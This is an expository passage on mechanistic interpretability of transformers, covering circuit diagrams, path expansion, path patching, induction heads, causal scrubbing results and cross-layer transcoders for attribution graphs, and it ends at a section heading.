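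A circuit diagram can also show nonlinear steps exactly. Taylor draws a bubble around everything that must be computed before a nonlinear function is applied. To unfreeze attention, we would replace $A^b$ with a bubble containing head b's QK circuit and two copies of the stream. The diagram would still be exact, but we couldn't split the bubble's contents into separate paths and move them outside it.

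A reader who has the numbers in the boxes can recompute every logit from this kind of diagram. The diagram doesn't show which terms matter, because a negligible virtual head looks the same as an important one. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) uses string diagrams that let a reader move between levels of detail.

### Selected subgraphs and schematics

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives a typical definition of a selected subgraph, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and the edges are the possible connections between them through the residual stream. A circuit marks each edge with 1 or 0. The later component receives the earlier one's output on the prompt if the edge is marked 1, and its output on a second, "corrupted" prompt if the edge is marked 0. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls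 this a hard circuit and proposes soft circuits, which give each edge a real number instead.

The choice of replacement values is part of a circuit's definition, but the nodes and arrows don't show it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer. In one compiled model, the edge from the input to an attention component carries only information about position. If we delete edges by replacing their values with zeros, the circuit must include this edge. If we use values from another prompt instead, the information about position is still there, so the circuit can leave the edge out. The model therefore has two correct diagrams, one for each way of deleting edges.

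Anyone with the model's weights, the marked edges and the replacement values can run the circuit and compare its output with the model's. But the drawing doesn't show how much the deleted edges carried, or whether a different selection of edges would have worked as well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a circuit in this sense need not be unique.

A schematic goes further by merging nodes and naming the groups. One example is the account of GPT-2 small with "Name Mover heads" and "S-Inhibition heads". Merging hides differences within a group. An arrow of strength 5 from a box of three heads could be the sum of contributions of 4, 4 and −3. One can't run a schematic without knowing which components belong to each box.

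Labels also add predictions that the expansion doesn't contain. Calling a head a "Name Mover" implies that it will move names on prompts nobody has tried. A schematic can therefore contain an error that a bare subgraph can't, because its labels may be wrong even if its arrows are right.

### Edges are factors, paths are terms

Even a carefully defined subgraph can't express every selection of paths. Suppose an attention-only model has three layers with one head each, and we hold the attention patterns fixed. Its graph has five nodes (the input, three heads and the output) and 10 edges, one from each node to every later node. The expansion has $2^3 = 8$ paths.

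Suppose we want to remove only the path through all three heads. It has four edges: input to head 1, head 1 to head 2, head 2 to head 3, and head 3 to output. Each edge also lies on a shorter path. If we delete the edge from head 1 to head 2, for example, we also remove the path that goes through those two heads and then straight to the output.

The algebra shows why. Information reaches head 2 either directly, which we can call $p$, or through head 1, which we can call $q$. It leaves head 2 either directly, $r$, or through head 3, $s$. The paths that use head 2 are

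$$(p + q)(r + s) = pr + ps + qr + qs .$$

The path through all three heads is the term $qs$ in the expanded form of the model. Deleting an edge sets one of the letters in the factored form to zero, and no set of deletions removes $qs$ while keeping the other three terms.

With two layers, every path has an edge that no other path uses, so we can keep any selection of paths by deleting edges. With three layers, there are 256 selections of paths, but deleting edges can produce only 160 of them. The gap widens quickly as layers are added, because a model with $L$ such layers has $(L+1)(L+2)/2$ edges but $2^L$ paths.

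| Layers, one head each | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 91 | 4,096 |

With twelve layers, there are $2^{91}$ ways to choose edges and $2^{4096}$ ways to choose paths, so almost no selection of paths corresponds to a selection of edges. The attention-only model of GPT-2's size has 23 trillion paths but only 9,793 edges.

Statisticians met the same problem in causal inference, for example when asking how much of a drug's effect passes through blood pressure. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) treats node interventions as a special case of edge interventions, and edge interventions as a special case of path interventions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) notes that every edge on a blocked path may also lie on some active path, as in the three-layer model.

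*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) explains that data may not determine the effect along a path if the graph contains a "recanting witness", a variable that would have to respond to the treatment for one path and ignore it for another. For example, nobody can observe a patient's blood pressure both with and without the treatment at the same time. In a neural network, researchers can compute a head's output under both conditions, so the practical obstacle is the number of paths.

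### What this means for methods that choose edges

Most automated methods search over edges because there are few enough of them to search. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. These methods usually treat whole heads and MLP layers as nodes, since smaller units would make the search much larger.

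The resulting diagram keeps every path that its edges form. If it contains all four edges of the three-head path and the edge from head 2 to the output, it also contains the path through heads 1 and 2 alone, even if that path does nothing useful.

A circuit diagram can also lose large terms that cancel each other. With attention frozen, an edge's contribution is the sum of the contributions from all paths that use it. If the path through heads 1 and 2 contributes +5 and the path through heads 1, 2 and 3 contributes −5, the edge from head 1 to head 2 scores zero. A method that drops low-scoring edges would then delete both paths, even though they are two of the largest terms in the expansion.

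Splitting a circuit diagram into finer nodes recovers some of the detail it drops. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a small transformer with four blocks, two of which are attention blocks. Giving queries and keys their own nodes raises the count to 23. The larger graph can show whether an earlier block affects where a head attends or what information it moves, but each edge may still represent many paths.

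### Path patching: choosing paths directly

Path patching is not restricted to edges. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure how one head affects another's queries, keys or values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalized it to any set of paths from input to output.

A hypothesis in their sense has four parts:

- a computational graph of the model;
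- a set of paths claimed to be important;
- a distribution of pairs of inputs, each with a reference input and a counterfactual one;
- a measure of how different two outputs are.

To test the hypothesis, one feeds the reference input to the important paths and the counterfactual input to all the others, then measures how far the output is from the model's output on the reference input. If the hypothesis is exactly right, the two outputs are the same.

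To give each path its own input, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every part of the graph whose output goes to more than one place, until each path starts from a separate copy of the input. For a model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, this gives

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original model. To test whether the path through both layers matters, we change only $x_3$.

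Path patching also works for nonlinear layers, because it runs them instead of splitting them. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares its input, with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. On the reference input, the model outputs 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing only $x_3$ lowers the output by 8, to 4, and changing only $x_2$ lowers it by 5, to 7. Changing both lowers it by 9 rather than by the sum of the two drops, 13. Path patching therefore measures the effect of a chosen set of paths, and in general these effects don't add up as the terms of the expansion do.

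Path patching lets researchers test the effect of specific routes through a model. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes a test of how the eleventh attention layer of GPT-2 small acts through the MLP in the same block. If we count whole layers, four routes lead from that MLP to the logits. The test changes the direct route and the one that passes only through the last MLP, but not the two that pass through the last attention layer.

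What counts as important also depends on the counterfactual inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model continued with a number 88.1 percent of the time. When they added noise to the number in one head's input, the rate fell to 82.5 percent. When they replaced it with a different number, the rate was 88.0 percent. They suggest that the head helps recognize that there is a number, whatever its value. If so, the head belongs in a diagram of how the model comes to write a number, but not in one of how it selects which number to write.

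Testing every path is rarely possible, so someone has to propose a set of paths to test or group the paths. Elhage and colleagues found an efficient way to group them by length in attention-only models. They freeze the attention patterns and run the model repeatedly. In the first run, they save each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. In each later run, they add the head outputs saved from the previous run, which allows paths through one more head. For a 12-layer model, 13 runs separate all the path lengths, however many paths there are of each length.

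The name "path patching" now also has a narrower use. Barez and colleagues define it as replacing the values along a single edge, which changes every path that continues from that edge. Readers therefore have to check whether a "path patching" result is about a path or an edge.

### Rigor and the case for drawing

It would be more useful to judge an account's rigor by whether its claims are definite enough for a calculation or an experiment to refute them than by how much it includes. A path-patching hypothesis meets this standard even if it names only 15 paths out of millions, because it specifies the inputs, the paths and the allowed difference. A schematic with vague labels and no stated inputs does not meet it, and neither does the claim that "the other terms are small" without a bound on them.

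Exact algebra doesn't prevent mistakes either. Elhage and colleagues published a diagram of how strongly the heads in a two-layer model compose, then had to correct it. To save computation, their software had moved the last matrix in a product to the front. This leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal) and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the matrix's overall size, which the composition score depends on. For example, if

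$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

then $AB$ has size 1 and $BA$ has size 0, although both have a trace of 0. The original diagram missed some of the composition in the model because of an error in the algebra behind it. In graphical notation, a trace is a closed loop, so the move is plainly allowed. In the size of a product, the same move would mean cutting lines and joining them differently.

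Researchers can also use a diagram, unlike a complete sum, to decide where to look first and to choose experiments on whatever passes along each arrow. Elhage and colleagues argue that without visualizations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are a very limited way to understand something as complicated as a neural network.

Exact diagrams can suggest experiments too. Khatri and colleagues broke published attention mechanisms into recurring parts, then used their notation to list every combination of up to five parts and remove the redundant ones. They trained models with each of the 14 remaining mechanisms and found that the structure of the mechanism didn't seem to affect performance on a representative task.

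Diagrams with the same nodes can also be compared across models and prompts. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a search for the attention routes that small transformers need for an arithmetic task. The search found 18 labeled connections across three independently trained models, and 17 of them appeared in all three. The weights would be much harder to compare, since two models can do the same thing with differently rotated residual streams. These routes are sufficient for most of the performance, but the search does not show that they are the only ones or the fewest possible.

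Comparing circuits across prompts needs more care. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) selected the top 10 percent of heads and MLP layers for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in six tasks and five models. It defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. With one common scoring method, the task circuit contained a median of 88.6 percent of the components selected for each prompt, which suggests a stable mechanism.

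But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Much of the agreement between prompts therefore came from components that matter for almost every task. When Li and Subramani selected single neurons instead, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but median coverage fell to 3.9 percent.

The circuits also depended on the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while one method applied to two different tasks produced circuits that shared 56 percent. Similar diagrams may therefore reflect a shared method more than a shared mechanism, so a comparison across prompts should use the same method throughout and include unrelated tasks as a control.

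## Induction heads: a circuit story checked against the full sum

The induction head is the best-known circuit derived from path expansion. It continues repeated sequences. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, where A and B are any two tokens, an induction head at the second [A] raises the logit of [B]. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights.

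A one-layer model can also copy earlier tokens, but it relies on which tokens tended to follow which in training. An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the text, so it can continue a sequence that never occurred in training.

### Two boxes and the terms behind them

The usual diagram has two boxes joined by an arrow. One box is a previous-token head in an early layer, and the other is the induction head in a later layer. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". The circuit then works in three steps:

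1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head attends to "urs" and adds information about it to the residual stream.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key at "ley", because that key now contains information about "urs".
3. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "ley".

The arrow between the boxes is K-composition. In the expansion of a second-layer attention score, first-layer head $a$ contributes $e_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, r_j^{a}$ to induction head $b$ on the key side. If head $a$ attends only to the previous token, then $r_j^{a} = W_{OV}^{a} W_E\, t_{j-1}$, and the term becomes

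$$t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a} W_E .$$

Elhage and colleagues write this term of the attention score as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, where $A^{\text{prev}}$ shifts the key side by one position. If the large entries of $W$ lie on its diagonal, the score is high wherever the token before the source position matches the current token.

The head picks out that position more sharply when its score is larger. Suppose there are 100 positions, and the matching one scores 8 while the others score 0. The softmax gives the match about 97 percent of the attention. If the match scores only 4, it gets 36 percent, and the other 99 positions share the rest. The head then adds a little to the logits of other tokens in the text, with more going to those that occur often. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction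 circuit can compute blends of this kind, which resemble the smoothed word counts of older statistical language models. As the matching score grows very large, the circuit approaches exact matching and copying.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first position and writes almost nothing to the residual stream. In Elhage and colleagues' models, that position holds a special start token.

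The diagram combines terms from two different sums. The arrow between the boxes is a term in an attention score, and the induction head's effect on the output is the single-head term $A^{b} \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{b} W_E)$ in the logits. The previous-token head affects that logit term only through the pattern $A^{b}$. If we freeze attention and list the paths to the logits, the induction head therefore seems to find the right token on its own.

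### Random tokens and eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model and tested the explanation in two ways. First, they repeated a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary three times and looked at where the heads attended. They scaled each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which discounts positions where a head attends by default but moves little information. The heads attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. This is a hard test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens.

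The other test used only the weights. If the explanation is right, $W$ should match each token with itself and the OV circuit should copy tokens, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues had used the same measure to detect copying in one-layer models. When they plotted all the heads by how positive the two sets of eigenvalues were, every induction head lay in the extreme corner where both are positive.

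Testing the K-composition term was not circular, even though these heads were noticed because of their strong K-composition. Strong composition means only that the matrix is large. Its eigenvalues could still have been negative, or as often negative as positive, and nothing about the selection favored heads with copying OV circuits.

Together, the tests are good evidence that the matching term exists and that the heads behave as it predicts. They don't show that the other terms in the attention score are unimportant.

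### Removing path terms by order

Elhage and colleagues tested the terms they wanted to leave out of their account of the logits. They had seen no strong V-composition in the model, which suggested they could ignore its virtual attention heads. But the 144 virtual heads might matter together even if each one were negligible.

Ordinary ablation can't remove these terms, because no single activation in the model corresponds to a virtual head. The method described earlier, which groups paths by length, avoids this problem. With the attention patterns frozen, each run adds the head outputs saved from the previous run, so it includes paths through one more head.

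We can try this on the two-position model from earlier, whose output is 0.5. With no head outputs added, the output at position 2 is the input there, 2. In that run, head 1 computes 3, and head 2, which reads only the original inputs, computes −1.75. Adding both to the input in the next run gives 3.25. During that run, head 2 reads a stream that includes head 1's output and computes −4.5, which replaces −1.75 in the last run.

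| Run with frozen patterns | Longest paths included | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No heads | 2 | |
| Second | One head | 2 + 3 − 1.75 = 3.25 | +1.25 |
| Third | Two heads | 2 + 3 − 4.5 = 0.5 | −2.75 |

The changes match the totals for the single-head paths and the virtual head in the earlier path table.

Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's loss on real text after each run and treated the difference in loss between consecutive runs as the marginal effect of the longer paths. Virtual heads had a fairly small marginal effect in their two-layer model. When they split the single-head paths by layer, the results suggested that the second-layer heads, which include the induction heads, were the ones to study. They warned that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

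Measuring the combined effect of the terms gives a better reason to leave them out of a diagram than showing that each one is small. The method has two limits. Loss isn't a sum over paths, so the marginal effect of the virtual heads depends on the order in which terms are added, and here the virtual heads are added last. Every run also uses the complete attention patterns, which already include all Q- and K-composition. The result therefore supports leaving virtual heads out of the diagram, but it doesn't test whether one previous-token head is enough to explain where the induction heads attend.

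### The corrected composition diagram

The evidence that one previous-token head was enough came from an incorrect diagram of composition scores. The published diagram showed significant K-composition between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads, and no other significant composition. The model therefore seemed to consist of a two-part circuit and other heads that did not compose with each other.

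The cause was the misplaced matrix described earlier. Written out in full, the K-composition score should have used the size of the first of these products, but the software computed the size of the second or of a similar rearrangement:

$$\lVert W_Q^{b\top} W_K^{b}\, W_O^{a} W_V^{a} \rVert_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert W_V^{a} W_Q^{b\top}\, W_K^{b} W_O^{a} \rVert_F .$$

Both products contain $W_K^{b} W_O^{a}$, which is large if the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. The second product also joins $W_V^{a}$ to $W_Q^{b\top}$, so it is large only if the later head's queries use the same directions of the stream that the earlier head copies from. An induction head needs this overlap because it compares the current token with one that the earlier head has copied. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

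Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later published a corrected diagram. It showed the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads to be as strong as before, but it also showed more composition elsewhere in the model. The main addition was that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah noted that induction heads in other models also often use more than the minimal circuit. Elhage and colleagues had already mentioned models in which one head attends a bit further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can compare two tokens instead of one.

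The bug did not affect the random-token and eigenvalue tests, so their results still stand. But those results came out as predicted even though the diagram was missing an input to two of the heads it was meant to explain, which shows that a test can confirm the terms in a diagram without revealing that others are missing.

### Testing the whole story by scrubbing

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a test for missing terms. The test replaces inputs that are unimportant according to the explanation with values computed on a different text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before. The method is closely related to path patching, and it simultaneously tests everything the explanation leaves out.

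A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. The researchers found two induction heads and one previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. They selected tokens after which induction usually helps more than bigram statistics do, and measured the model's loss on the next token. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. They scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

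If the two-box picture is right, the induction heads' queries should come only from the current token's embedding, their values only from the attended token's embedding, and their keys only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35 percent of the gap, which leaves the loss at about 0.194.

The researchers then relaxed the restrictions step by step. The table gives the percentage recovered when they restricted only the queries, only the keys, only the values, or all three.

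| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box picture | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also runs four first-layer heads without restrictions | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead treats three of those four as attending to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
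| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the two-box picture, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Errors in the three inputs seem to compound, as expected for a head that needs the right query, key and value at once.

The largest error was in the queries, where the two-box diagram has no arrow. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the stream. The researchers suggested that the induction heads had learned to read the token in this altered form. In the second row of the table, the first-layer heads use attention patterns from an unrelated text, which preserves their average effect but removes any dependence on the present text. This change raised the figure for queries from 51 to 76 percent.

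In the third row, the heads can match longer sequences. If a text contains [X][A][B] and later [X][A], matching both [X] and [A] is better evidence that [B] will come next than matching [A] alone. Using the last three tokens captured nearly all of this effect.

The next two rows show that an imperfect score can also come from the way a test represents an explanation. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token in the text. All the copies have the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the heads had attended only to the current position. But the attention pattern varies from text to text, and a pattern from an unrelated text puts the attention in the wrong places. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unconstrained raised the total to 91 percent but made the explanation less specific. Treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current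 token brought the total to 86 percent while still making a definite claim about what they do.

The last row accounts for the previous-token head behaving differently around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a period. In "I've", for example, it tends to skip the apostrophe and attend from "ve" to "I". The researchers divided positions into typical and atypical, and replaced each attention pattern only with one from a position of the same kind.

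These results support the two-box picture as a summary of the algorithm, but not as a list of the terms that implement it. The heads do match and copy, but the information they match reaches them by many routes. The percentages measure average loss on selected tokens, not the share of the mechanism explained. They can be negative or exceed 100, and the researchers found lower percentages when they measured all tokens.

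Some of the people who first described induction heads were asked to guess how much the two-box diagram would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. Specialists evidently didn't think the diagram was complete, but a newcomer easily could. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes the two heads as a circuit sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. This is true in the sense that two such heads can implement the algorithm, but it would be wrong to infer that they account for most of what the induction heads do in a trained model.

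### One behavior, more than one mechanism

Finding the term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ in a model's weights is practical only in small attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wanted to study larger models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by behavior instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

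Later studies often measure only the attention part. For example, one can repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and record the average weight a head gives to the correct position. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

A high score doesn't show how the head finds the position. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose "urs" is at positions 20 and 80. An earlier head at position 80 attends to position 20 and copies its position vector. The induction head's query turns this into the vector for position 21, so the head attends there and finds "ley".

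This mechanism uses Q-composition. The earlier head writes at the second "urs", where it affects the query, rather than at the first "ley", where it would affect the key. No head has to attend to the previous token. The mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has. Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys instead, so they can't use the mechanism in this form.

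One can also build part of the mechanism into the architecture. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each key is a learned mixture of a position's own key and the key before it:

$$k_j' = \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}.$$

The mixture serves the same function as the previous-token head, so even a single layer can match and copy. With this change, induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning still appeared together, but at a different point in training.

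*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes another variant in masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. In the first layer, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that attend to the next one both feed the induction heads. In the run examined in most detail, removing either the previous-token head or the next-token head reduced induction far more than removing any other first-layer head. Letting the model also match tokens two positions away nearly doubled the induction score. This agrees with the causal scrubbing finding that induction heads use more context than the simple account describes.

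All of these heads would pass the attention test on repeated tokens, or a version of it adapted to text on both sides, but their circuit diagrams differ. A behavioral score is therefore a good way to find candidates, but drawing the arrow into the induction head requires testing whether the earlier head affects the induction head's queries or its keys.

### Which heads drive in-context learning?

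Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. They rated their evidence for the proposal as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

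Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot learning, a different ability that is also called in-context learning. The prompt shows several examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and the model has to solve a new example. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear, then replaced one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts. A head scores highly if this makes the right answer more likely.

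In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. In most models, the top function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing only induction heads that were not among the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

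The two measures of in-context learning gave opposite results. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues. Induction heads seem to help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, while few-shot tasks depend mainly on other heads. The removal test can't rule out that induction heads also contribute to few-shot tasks, since other heads may compensate when induction heads are removed.

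In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more general function-vector mechanism, but this does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

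The boundary between the categories is also blurred. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns instead of literal token sequences, and concludes that these heads' outputs can be regarded as function vectors.

### MLPs and memorization

The two-box diagram leaves out MLPs, which most of the models in these studies have. In the smallest Pythia model, according to *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, and removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The MLP may not take part in the matching, since removing a whole MLP layer can damage many things at once. But the drop from removing the head does not show that attention alone produces the copying.

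*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows how an MLP can be part of an induction circuit in a very small, two-layer model. The model predicts sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, with transition probabilities that come from a fixed set of tables. When training includes enough different tables, the model forms an induction head that estimates these probabilities from the sequence itself. Although an induction head doesn't need an MLP, cutting the connections one at a time showed that this head's queries, keys and values run mainly through the first MLP.

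With few tables, the same architecture instead memorizes them, identifies which one produced the sequence, and predicts from that table. This circuit has no induction head. With an intermediate number of tables, the model first forms the induction circuit and later replaces it with the memorizing one. So the fact that predictions improve over the course of a prompt does not by itself indicate induction.

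### The two-part pattern in larger models

In larger models, researchers still find circuits that match and copy, but the heads often match on something more abstract than a token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages or between kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

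In a poem, one such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". To see why, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The strongest pair matched a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit copied the line break. The two circuits have the same roles as in the small model, except that the QK circuit matches a sound instead of a token.

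Labels based on one task can still be too narrow. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for selecting multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts where it attended most strongly. The head seems to repeat relevant content from earlier in the text more generally.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a whole few-shot circuit in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers then compare the new sentence's class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels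 that match. The writers take the place of the previous-token head, and the readers act as induction heads that match by class.

To test this, Gao and Gao changed parts of the prompt, moved the resulting keys or values into a run on the original, and measured the change in the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. In Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the margin by 7.18, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86 percent of this change. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, and the keys at the label tokens accounted for 2.35 of that. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. This is direct evidence that the keys encode the class and the values encode the label, as the induction pattern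 requires.

The circuit also has parts that a simple induction diagram lacks. One signal indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first position and favor neither label. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which would otherwise be too high.

Most of these parts are groups whose members are hard to tell apart by their individual effects. No single head contributes more than 0.2 directly to the answer's logit, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. A diagram that kept only heads with a direct contribution above 0.25 would contain no readers. Removing six named writers had no more impact than removing six random heads from the same layers, although the top 20 writers together accounted for 64 to 92 percent of the effect.

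Other ways of ranking heads can also miss an essential part of the circuit. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behavior departs from what token types and their usual co-occurrence predict. Three induction heads rank in the top twenty, but the previous-token heads that feed them rank near the bottom because attending one position back is predictable.

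Gao and Gao report that the heads they name are enough to reproduce the behavior. But when they changed the class of the new sentence, only 60 percent of the effect on the answer passed through the readers, and amplifying a few readers could not make up for the loss of the others. The same roles appeared in all three models, but different heads filled them.

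## Attribution graphs: path sums in a replacement model, then pruned

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads. MLPs are harder to include because a path can't pass through their nonlinear neurons, and those neurons are hard to label because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs avoid both problems by replacing the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to approximate a model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, then expanded the modified model into paths, one prompt at a time. Before pruning, the expansion is an exact description of the modified model, not of the original. They applied the method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

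### Training a substitute for the MLPs

The basic tool is a transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many units, called features, but only a few are active on any token. A path can pass through these features because they describe how the layer gets from its input to its output. Sparse autoencoders also learn features, but they reconstruct a vector from itself, so their features describe what the model represents at one point.

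Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream that layer $\ell$'s features read, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

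JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and one decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

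Here $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a moderate one, and training reduces the penalty mainly by making fewer features active. The penalty also includes the size of the decoder vectors, because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match.

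The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

Training a CLT for a small model doesn't require a large laboratory. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 processor-hours.

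### Running the substitute on its own

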